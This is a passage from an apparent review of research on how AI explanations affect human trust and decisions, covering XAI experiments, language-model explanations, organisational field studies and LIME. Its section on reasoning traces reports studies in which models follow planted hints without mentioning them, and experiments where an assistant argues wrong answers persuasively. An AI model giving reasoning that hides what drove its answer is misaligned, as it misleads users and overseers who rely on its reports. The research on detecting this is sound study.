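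Ventura and colleagues tested a warning closer to the first kind. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, one saw examples of confident predictions, one saw examples of unconfident predictions, and one saw both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot.

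The warning had no clear effect on overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for differences between the groups. Its effect on ratings of individual predictions was inconsistent and appeared mainly in comparison with people who had seen no examples. People's ratings also didn't come to match the AI's accuracy better as they went through the cases, which isn't surprising because nobody told them which predictions were correct.

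The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Part of this effect may be an artefact of the measure, which was the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's accuracy on the cases they saw. That accuracy differed between sets of cases, so the distance would have differed even if everyone had given the same ratings. The study recorded only ratings, so it can't show whether a warning would stop someone from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

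### The case for giving up on explanations

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with 49 authors, that post hoc explanations of complex models can't give users the right level of trust, and that researchers should stop trying to make them do so. They don't object to readable models, or to developers using such explanations for debugging.

One argument is that an account of a large neural network can't be both faithful and simple enough for users to understand. Another is that an explanation describes the model when the user needs to know about the world. For example, a heatmap on a mammogram may highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but she needs to know whether to take a biopsy.

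In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't prevent this drop, but the figure doesn't show that they contributed to it, because it includes the effect of the biased advice itself.

Afroogh and his co-authors want to replace explanations with testing by qualified experts, who would certify how well AI systems perform. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have safely prescribed for decades based on clinical testing, without fully understanding how it works.

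The factory results count against the strongest version of their view. A heatmap on a circuit board is a simple post hoc explanation, and it helped workers follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The dilemma doesn't arise there, because a worker can check the marked spot for a missing component without understanding the network. Certification can't replace that check, because nobody can tell from a certificate of 95% accuracy which outputs are wrong.

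Their argument is much stronger for forecasts, where the user has nothing to compare the explanation with. There, a record of the model's tested accuracy on similar applicants would help the loan officer more than Ana's table does.

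## Written explanations and reasoning traces from language models

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation came from a separate calculation on the model or from a researcher. A language model writes both the answer and the explanation, and nothing forces the explanation to describe how the model reached the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such explanations give reasons to think the answer is correct, which aren't necessarily the reasons the model gave it.

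A language model can also write good reasons for almost any answer. If the bank asks for the case against lending to Ana, the model can cite her debts and her two late payments. If the bank asks for the case in favour, the model can cite her eight years in one job and an income larger than her total debt. Both texts would be fluent and factually correct, so a loan officer who read only one would probably find it convincing.

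Developers train models towards the responses that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long ones. Kim and her co-authors think this is why models give long explanations. The training rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness, which raters can't see.

### What reasoning traces leave out

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, which makes the trace look like better evidence than an explanation written afterward, but the trace can still omit something that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in the prompt. Suppose a model would normally recommend giving Ana the loan, but recommends refusal after an officer adds the note "I think we should refuse this one" to her file. If the trace discusses only Ana's debts, it omits the note that changed the recommendation.

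Turpin and colleagues tested language models with hints in 2023, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did the same in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write a trace before answering. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models in both studies frequently followed the hint without mentioning it.

Models mention some kinds of hints far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Someone reading the traces would learn about the harmful hints but assume that the model had solved the other puzzles unaided. *Lie to Me* also cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models not trained to reason. However, the comparison covered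 only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user.

How developers train reasoning models may help explain these gaps. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), developers of models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero reward a trace if it ends in the correct answer, without directly assessing its contents. This encourages steps that help produce correct answers, whether or not they form a valid argument.

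Traces do influence answers, though. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests for which more than 99% of their responses included a particular item. When the researchers inserted a hint into the trace that steered the model away from that item, the item appeared 73 to 92 percentage points less often. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing steps long after their answer is fixed.

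Planted hints are artificial, so these tests don't measure how many ordinary traces are unfaithful. They do show that even a careful reader, who may spot a wrong step, can't find an influence that the trace never mentions. To detect such an influence, someone has to change the input and run the model again, or use tools that examine the model's internals.

### Long and persuasive explanations

Readers tend to treat a long explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. The researchers recorded each answer and the probability the model assigned to it, then had the model explain the answer. Participants saw the explanation but not the probability. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam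 questions and GPT-4o on trivia.

People overestimated how often the models were right, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of these questions right, so anyone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and his co-authors had the models write explanations of three lengths. Longer ones made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length. They also tried matching the wording to the model's own probability, so that an explanation of a doubtful answer began by expressing doubt. People's confidence then came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's probability was useful information that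 the default explanations had left out.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared explanations written to be more or less persuasive. They asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o. A quarter of them got no explanation, and the rest read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

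Accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive texts seemed to put some readers off, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

Participants in this experiment learned the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations help mainly when people get such feedback, but here the explanations didn't help even with it. Each person judged only 20 cases after a short practice, so longer experience might still help.

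Readers also have trouble recognising deliberately misleading explanations. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people reported nearly the same trust in them as in honest ones.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Kim and colleagues looked for features of a response that might help people notice mistakes. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The researchers prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

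| Feature of the response | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Sources | People relied on it more, but the effect was smaller | People relied on it less |
| Explanation that contradicts itself | Not tested | People relied on it less than with no explanation |

The result for contradictions is the least certain because the researchers didn't add any. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain contradictions, and those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

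Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people in Kim's experiment clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time, and suspect that the sources' credibility mattered more than their content. But a credible source should make a wrong answer more believable too, and people relied on wrong answers less when sources were provided. The minority who clicked probably account for some of that reduction.

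Warren and her co-authors made the evidence easier to reach. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

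Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation measurably changed either rate. But people who had explanations read less. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have substituted the explanation for some of the evidence. They didn't have to judge the claims themselves, so the experiment can't show whether those who read less would have made more mistakes.

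Even experts can look for the wrong signs in an explanation. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams with AI systems. On collaborative questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time.

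Every team saw explanations, so the tournament can't show how much the explanations contributed. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. Agreement between AI systems accounted for 54.8% of these changes and explanations for only 4.4%.

The researchers also compared which features of the explanations went with correct answers and which went with the players' choices. Coherent reasoning and a good grasp of the question were signs that the AI was right. Players were drawn more to explanations that contained quotations or shared words with the question. Only the use of specific clues from the question was among the strongest signs of both a correct answer and a player's choice.

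### Visual puzzles and law questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations helped greatly on one task but not at all on another.

The first task was a visual puzzle in which people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

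In another experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each. Those without help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each option made no measurable difference.

When the AI in this experiment was wrong, people who read its written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% of the time for those who saw probabilities. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations also may not be responsible for the gap, because the explanations and the probabilities came from different models and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group.

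The second task used logic questions from the US law school admission test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
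| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points, to well above the AI's own 60%. About 16 points came from questions the AI answered correctly and the other 8 from questions it got wrong, so people weren't just deferring to it more.

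Each group had 20 people, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 24 points. The evidence that people corrected more of the AI's mistakes is weaker than the evidence on accuracy, because the paper reports identical test results for the two, which suggests a copying error. Even with the AI's explanations, people left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

### Finding the wrong step

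People may also find errors more easily in some formats than in others. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge and present its reasoning in six formats. They planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in some of the traces and asked 50 people to find it. The table shows four of the formats.

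| Format | Favourite of | Saw an error in a correct trace | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the steps | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Lim and his co-authors conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain steps better. The preference is slight, at 13 of 50 people (26%) versus 11 (22%). The evidence on false alarms is also thin, because each person judged each format only once for errors, so the 19.2% for plans is five people out of 26. The difference in locating errors is much larger, though the paper gives no significance tests. People did nearly as well with a series of smaller problems as with plain steps, so structure doesn't always make mistakes harder to find. Plans and templates may do so because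 they add text that a reader has to connect to the calculation.

The test covers only mistakes visible in the text. Someone who found every planted error would still miss a hint that changed the answer but didn't appear in the trace.

### Repeated conversations

People often use the same assistant repeatedly, which gives them a chance to learn how reliable it is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they learn this. Students first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

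The table shows how many students ended up with the assistant's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, this was a question they had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant's answer was always wrong.

| Fifth question | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
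|---|---|---|
| Unsure, learned the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students followed a consistently wrong assistant about as often as a consistently right one (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the wrong assistant as making more mistakes but followed it just as often.

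Feedback taught students whether to trust the assistant but didn't help them judge its arguments. In the third experiment, a good record made students more likely to accept a bad argument. After the assistant had given four correct answers, its argument led 67% of students to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about, compared with 38% of those who had never learned that the assistant's earlier answers were correct. Other students saw only a one-line hint giving the assistant's answer. They followed it less often, but a good record had a similar effect. 25% followed a hint from an assistant that had been right, compared with 6% for one that had been wrong.

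The conversation itself also had an effect. Across all groups in the third experiment, 42% of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. In a fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers given the same instructions. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

An assistant told to defend a wrong answer differs from one that makes an honest mistake, because an honest mistake might come with signs of doubt or a contradiction that a reader could notice. The experiments therefore show how persuasive a wrong explanation can be, but not how often people would follow an ordinary assistant's errors.

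### Does being able to check the text explain the results?

Many of these findings fit Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Nobody can tell from a student's study habits whether the student passed, and in that task explanations led people to follow the AI more without making them more accurate. Readers can easily check a contradiction without outside knowledge, and contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In the fact-checking experiment, every group could read the evidence, so an explanation had little to add. On law questions, which contain all the facts needed to answer them, the AI's explanations helped a great deal.

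Whether people can check a text also depends on what they know. Jones and his co-authors pooled their experiments to see whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. For people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, being right made the AI about 1 percentage point more persuasive. For people who had been 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because those who were already right were harder to mislead.

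The results for the visual puzzles are harder to explain. These puzzles also show everything on the screen, so a reader could check a statement such as "each row has one more triangle than the last" by counting. Cohen and her co-authors suggest that people find it hard to translate words into shapes. That is plausible, since the written routes in Vasconcelos's maze experiments didn't help either. However, nobody measured how much effort it took to check the puzzle explanations.

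Being able to check an explanation doesn't guarantee that it will help. On the law questions, people got 55.5% right with the expert's explanations and 72.5% with the AI's, although they could check both against the same facts. The expert's explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations also hadn't helped people more than the AI's answer and confidence alone.

The number of options an explanation covers may matter too. For the law questions, the researchers had the model write a sentence or two on each of the four possible answers, but for the puzzles they had the model justify only its chosen answer. People who read about every option can compare the reasons, much as people in the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues judged better when they saw the evidence for each price. But the two tasks also used different models and kinds of problem, so Cohen's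 results can't show which difference was responsible.

Researchers could test what caused the gain by having the same model explain either all four options or only its own choice on the same law questions. If the gain came from comparing options, most of it should disappear when the model explains only its own choice. If the gain stayed the same, the clarity of the model's writing would be a likelier cause.

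## How explanations are used inside organisations

Most participants in the experiments so far used an AI for an hour or less and never used it again. A loan officer at Ana's bank uses the same model every day, already has opinions about who repays, and may have to defend a bad loan to her manager. Researchers in information systems, who mostly work in business schools, study how people in firms, hospitals and markets use computer systems. They were studying how explanations affect users well before machine learning became common.

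### When people look at an explanation

After MYCIN, builders of expert systems (programs that apply rules supplied by human experts) assumed that their programs should provide explanations. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) points out that nobody had a theory of why users would want them.

Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), reviewed the experiments on these systems and proposed that people consult an explanation when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to continue a task. The loan officer would open the explanation of Ana's 410 if she had expected a pass, if she were new to the job, or if she needed to know whether the formula had counted a debt that Ana repaid last week.

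A user may leave an explanation closed if opening it takes even a little effort. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation on the design of expert systems, suggests that having to press a single key can affect whether people look. Gregor and Benbasat recommend tailoring explanations to the case at hand and showing them automatically, or putting them behind a link if they would get in the way.

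Their theory implies that when explanations are optional, people will miss mistakes that match what they already expect. If the officer already thinks Ana is a poor risk, she won't be surprised by a refusal, so she has no reason to open the explanation and find the late payments that the bank recorded in error.

### Which explanations persuade

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system could give a trace (the steps that led to its conclusion), a justification (the reasons behind a step) or a strategy (its overall plan for solving the problem). Justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most.

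In Ana's case, a trace would show that two late payments lowered her score by 60 points, and a justification would explain why late payments predict default. Feature attributions are much closer to traces, so they leave out the justification, which the auditors found most convincing and which Miller says people want.

Ye and Johnson expected their result to apply wherever decisions have serious consequences and it is hard to check whether they are right. But in such cases a persuasive justification can also lead people to accept a wrong conclusion, and the experiment measured changes in belief, not whether audits improved.

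Online shops have a further reason to explain, because customers may doubt a recommendation program's motives as well as its ability. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation agents for electronic commerce*, built a program that gave shopping advice and tested how three kinds of explanation affected three beliefs about it:

| Explanation | Belief in competence | Belief in benevolence | Belief in integrity |
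|---|---|---|---|
| How the program reached its advice | Raised | Raised | – |
| Why it asked or advised something | – | Raised | – |
| What trade-offs the choice involved | – | – | Raised |

Benevolence here means acting in the customer's interest, and integrity means being honest and keeping to acceptable principles. Wang's earlier thesis on the same kind of program, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents* (2005), found that people who trusted the program more were also more willing to adopt it.

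A shop can use these results to gain trust it doesn't deserve. If it programmed the agent to favour products with high profit margins, a friendly explanation of why the agent asks about the customer's needs might still make the agent seem benevolent.

### Beliefs that outlast the advice

Unlike an expert system, which contains what human experts already know, a learned model may have found patterns that no expert has noticed, and an explanation can pass those patterns on to the user. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) tested whether people adopt these patterns and keep using them once the AI is no longer available.

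In their first experiment, 607 members of the public played an investment game. A player could keep 10 units of money or hand them to a stranger, who would either pay the 10 back or keep everything. The researchers doubled any repayment, so a player who handed over the money ended up with 20 units or nothing. The strangers had made their choices in an earlier study. Players saw ten facts about each stranger, such as how patient or competitive they were.

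Players first judged ten strangers without help. They then judged 20 others with the help of a model's predictions, and one group also saw a LIME chart of how much each trait raised or lowered the prediction. Finally, everyone judged the original ten again without help. The table shows how often they made the choice that paid more.

| | Alone | With the AI | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
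| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations made players worse at the task, and the effect lasted after the explanations were removed. Much of the decline came from how players judged competitiveness. They already suspected that very competitive people would keep the money, and the charts showed competitiveness counting heavily against repayment. By the last stage, players who had seen the charts weighed competitiveness about two and a half times as heavily as they had at the start.

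When the model predicted that one of the most competitive strangers would repay, players with charts refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction. The accuracy figures imply that these predictions were all correct, so every refusal was a mistake. The predictions already included a penalty for competitiveness, so players who penalised these strangers for it again were probably counting the same evidence twice.

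The charts also showed that agreeableness, the trait players relied on most, hardly mattered. Players gave it less weight while they could see the charts, then went back to relying on it.

For the second experiment, Bauer and his co-authors recruited 153 professionals from the German property industry. The professionals priced apartments that differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters. Before and after the task, they stated how many euros per square metre they thought each feature added or subtracted. These beliefs shifted by an average of €299 among people who saw predictions with SHAP values, compared with €165 among those who saw only predictions and €166 among those who had no help.

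When experts were confident in a belief, an explanation that agreed with it influenced them about three times as strongly as one that contradicted it. Less confident experts showed no clear difference. Explanations were therefore least effective at correcting firmly held beliefs.

The experts then priced, without help, an apartment in Chemnitz, a medium-sized eastern city with a very different housing market.

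| Green voters in the Chemnitz district | Had no help earlier | Had seen predictions | Had seen predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low share | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| High share | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

For the western cities, the explanations showed a price gap of about €1,265 per square metre between districts with many and few Green voters. Experts who had seen these explanations applied the same pattern to Chemnitz, a city the model had no information about, and exaggerated it, estimating the gap there at about €2,950.

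Each of these averages comes from at most about 30 people, and the accuracy of the Chemnitz estimates did not differ measurably between the groups. Both experiments tested later decisions within the same session, so they can't show whether the changes last for weeks. But they reveal an effect that Haag's meta-analysis could not have detected, because it compared only decisions people made while they had help. If a bank adds attributions to its model, its officers may start to judge applicants differently even when the model is switched off.

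### Knowing when to hand over a case

Some firms let employees choose which cases to handle themselves and which to leave to an AI. To choose well, they need to know which cases they are bad at. *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people recognise those cases.

In the first of two experiments, 149 German estate agents each had four apartments to price. Before seeing the AI's estimate for an apartment, they decided whether to delegate the pricing to it. One group first studied charts showing how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the model's estimates. An estimate counted as right if it fell within 10% of the listing price.

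| | No explanation | Charts of the model's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected success rate | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual success rate | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The charts lowered the agents' confidence but did not clearly improve their estimates or change how accurate they thought the AI was. The agents still thought they were three times as good as they actually were.

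More delegation explains only part of the drop in error. If agents with charts had delegated 54% of the apartments but chosen them no better than the other group, the average error would have been about €290,000. The rest of the improvement suggests that they kept cases they could handle. As a check, the researchers had agents decide on one apartment before seeing any details of it, and the charts brought no measurable improvement for that apartment. However, each agent had only four apartments, and a few expensive ones could strongly affect an average in euros.

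Delegating every case would have produced an average error of €113,524, lower than that of either group's choices. An ideal allocator, who gave each case to whichever of the two would come closer, would have reduced it to €92,450.

The second experiment used 30 real loans and a simple right-or-wrong score, and the gain was much smaller. Von Zahn and colleagues analysed data from 152 people who worked in finance or insurance. Charts raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%.

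This experiment also measured participants' confidence on each loan. In an earlier test, people had judged 80.5% of the easier loans correctly and 46.2% of the harder ones. Without charts, participants were 69.8% confident on the easier loans and 67.5% confident on the harder ones, so they barely noticed the difference. With charts, the figures were 66.2% and 61.0%. The gap in confidence doubled to about 5 points, still far smaller than the 34-point gap in performance. On the easier loans, participants were underconfident even without charts, and the charts made them slightly more so.

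Confidence fell mainly among people who felt that the AI's reasoning was unlike their own. In Bauer's experiments the opposite happened, and explanations worked best on people who already agreed with them. Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that the type of explanation matters, because an overview of the whole model can show people what they have overlooked, whereas explanations of single cases give them repeated chances to confirm what they believe. The two studies also involved different decisions. Self-doubt is enough to make someone delegate a case, but changing how they price an apartment requires them to accept a different account of what determines prices.

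An officer's self-doubt helps only if the model is more reliable than she is. If the bank's model had learned to favour years of service because of the civil servants in its data, an officer who found this strange might wrongly conclude that she had missed something.

### Who feels responsible

Employees may also check less carefully if they feel the AI is responsible for the result. To study this, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000 (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw SHAP values for a few of the car's features.

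The researchers altered some of the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, people corrected 0.6 wrong answers and changed 1.0 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice did slightly more harm than good.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who found the AI transparent also tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Among people with similar trust in the AI and views on its responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people resist bad advice but also weakens their resistance by making them trust the AI more and feel less responsible.

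The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they couldn't do the same with trust or a sense of responsibility. They also measured these attitudes after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it highly to justify their choice. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful changes was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful changes per person over 12 cars, which could easily be chance.

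Participants in the experiment also had little at stake. An online worker who blames the AI for a wrong car price loses nothing, but a professional may have to answer for a mistake even if the AI suggested it.

### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes an in-depth field study at a major US hospital, where radiologists in three departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate the age of a child's bones.

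The tools' results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before. A second opinion from another doctor usually helps because the two can discuss why they disagree. With these tools, radiologists had to decide how to handle a conflict without knowing the reason for it.

All three departments nominally had AI-assisted diagnosis, but radiologists in only one consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements. They put effort into what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation*, relating the tool's results to their own knowledge until they could decide how to interpret them. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this and didn't factor the results into their decisions.

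The radiologists could still use the tools without explanations, but they had to find the reasons themselves, which takes time. Suppose a tool meant to save time disagrees with a radiologist on 10 of the 60 scans she reads in a day. If she needs five minutes to resolve each disagreement, the tool adds 50 minutes to her day. These checks delay the next patient, whereas a participant who checks an AI's answer in a laboratory study is only bored for a few minutes.

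The study doesn't show that better explanations would have changed how radiologists in the other two departments responded, because no department had a version of its tool that gave reasons. The departments also differed in their tools and in the diagnoses they made, and either difference could have influenced the radiologists' responses. Researchers also can't establish by watching people work whether using an AI's results leads to better diagnoses.

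### A readable algorithm that staff overruled

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on whether a readable model solves the problem of opacity. Employees at a large multinational fashion company used two algorithms to decide how many of each product to send to each shop. They could understand one algorithm but not the other.

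Employees overruled the readable algorithm more often, and the company got worse results with it. The researchers interviewed employees and identified two reasons.

One was *overconfident troubleshooting*, in which employees who could follow the readable algorithm's logic thought they could see where it went wrong and corrected it. Suppose a simple rule sends each shop the average weekly number of handbags it sold over the past four weeks. A shop sold 10 a week, so the rule sends 10. An employee remembers that it rained for two of those weeks and sends 15. Her reason is sensible, but rain may have made little difference to sales, and if the shop sells 11, the rule was closer. With the unreadable algorithm, she would have had no obvious way to adjust for the rain.

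The other reason employees accepted the unreadable algorithm was that colleagues whose judgement they respected had helped to develop and test it. Sara Brown explains in an article for MIT's business school that people's view of an algorithm's advice depends on what they know about how it was created as well as how it works. A colleague's word gave employees some evidence of how well the algorithm performed.

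The social reason also makes the experiment harder to interpret, because the readable and unreadable versions were different algorithms and employees had different grounds for trusting them. The result can't show how much of the difference came from readability alone. To measure that, the company would have to show one algorithm's workings to some employees and hide them from others.

Accepting the algorithm's advice more often was profitable here because the advice was better than the employees' corrections. If the algorithm had been sending winter coats to stores where it was summer, the company would have wanted employees who felt able to overrule it. The result therefore does not mean that companies should hide how their algorithms work.

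### Expertise, responsibility and missing outcomes

The retail result looks like the reverse of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's apartment experiments, in which people who saw the model's formula corrected a badly wrong apartment price less than people who didn't. Prior expertise may explain the difference. The online participants had no theory of New York property prices to set against the formula, whereas the company's employees knew the shops and products and had many theories of their own. The confident property experts in Bauer's second experiment also resisted explanations that contradicted them. An effect found in a laboratory study with novices can therefore run in the opposite direction among the people who will use the system.

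Field research also shows that employees have to think about how a decision will look afterwards. In AJMC's 2026 interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability*, the psychologist Michael Bernstein discusses research suggesting that jurors' views of a radiologist's responsibility for an error depend partly on whether they reviewed the images once or twice when using AI. A radiologist who knows this might read a scan again to protect herself, even if the AI's explanation has convinced her.

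Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose giving AI and radiologists clearly separate roles, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025). They argue that blending AI into radiologists' work has largely fallen short, leaving radiologists caught between distrust and dependence. With separate roles, radiologists would have fewer disagreements with AI to resolve and less need for explanations of individual results. But somebody would still have to decide which cases the AI can handle, a choice that von Zahn's estate agents found so difficult.

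In workplaces, researchers often cannot observe the outcomes they need. If the fashion company sends a shop 10 handbags and all 10 sell, nobody knows whether it could have sold 20. Experiments with old cases, such as the loans that von Zahn and colleagues used, avoid this problem because the researchers already know how each case ended. Trials with clinicians can do the same with confirmed diagnoses. The drawback is that participants know their decisions will not affect any borrower or patient.

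## Explanations for finding and fixing faults in predictive models

A developer, unlike a loan officer, can change the model and run it again. She works in a loop of suspecting a fault, locating its cause, changing the data or the model, and testing whether the fault is gone.

The formula at Ana's bank adds 5 points for each year in a job, perhaps only because many of the bank's past customers were civil servants. Attributions for a few thousand applicants could make the bank's developer suspicious if years of service turn out to matter more than an experienced lender would expect. But attributions can't locate the cause, because the formula doesn't use an applicant's employer. She has to find the civil servants in the customer records. After she changes the formula, new attributions can confirm that years of service count for less, but only the repayment records of other borrowers can show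 that the new formula predicts better.

### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME, the method behind the charts in Bauer's investment game, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It doesn't need access to the inside of the model. It relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single input, and it works in four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of a picture.
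2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features. The weights in this sum are the explanation.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a message comes from a discussion group about atheism and not from one about Christianity. The message contains the words "posting", "church" and "Friday", and the classifier gives these made-up outputs:

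| Words left in the message | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|
| posting, church, Friday | 65% |
| church, Friday | 10% |
| posting, Friday | 85% |
| posting, church | 65% |
| Friday | 30% |

A simple sum fits all five rows. It starts at 30%, adds 55 points if "posting" is present, and subtracts 20 if "church" is. "Friday" has no effect. The explanation would therefore show that the classifier relies mainly on "posting", a word unrelated to religion.

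Real outputs rarely fit this neatly, so LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

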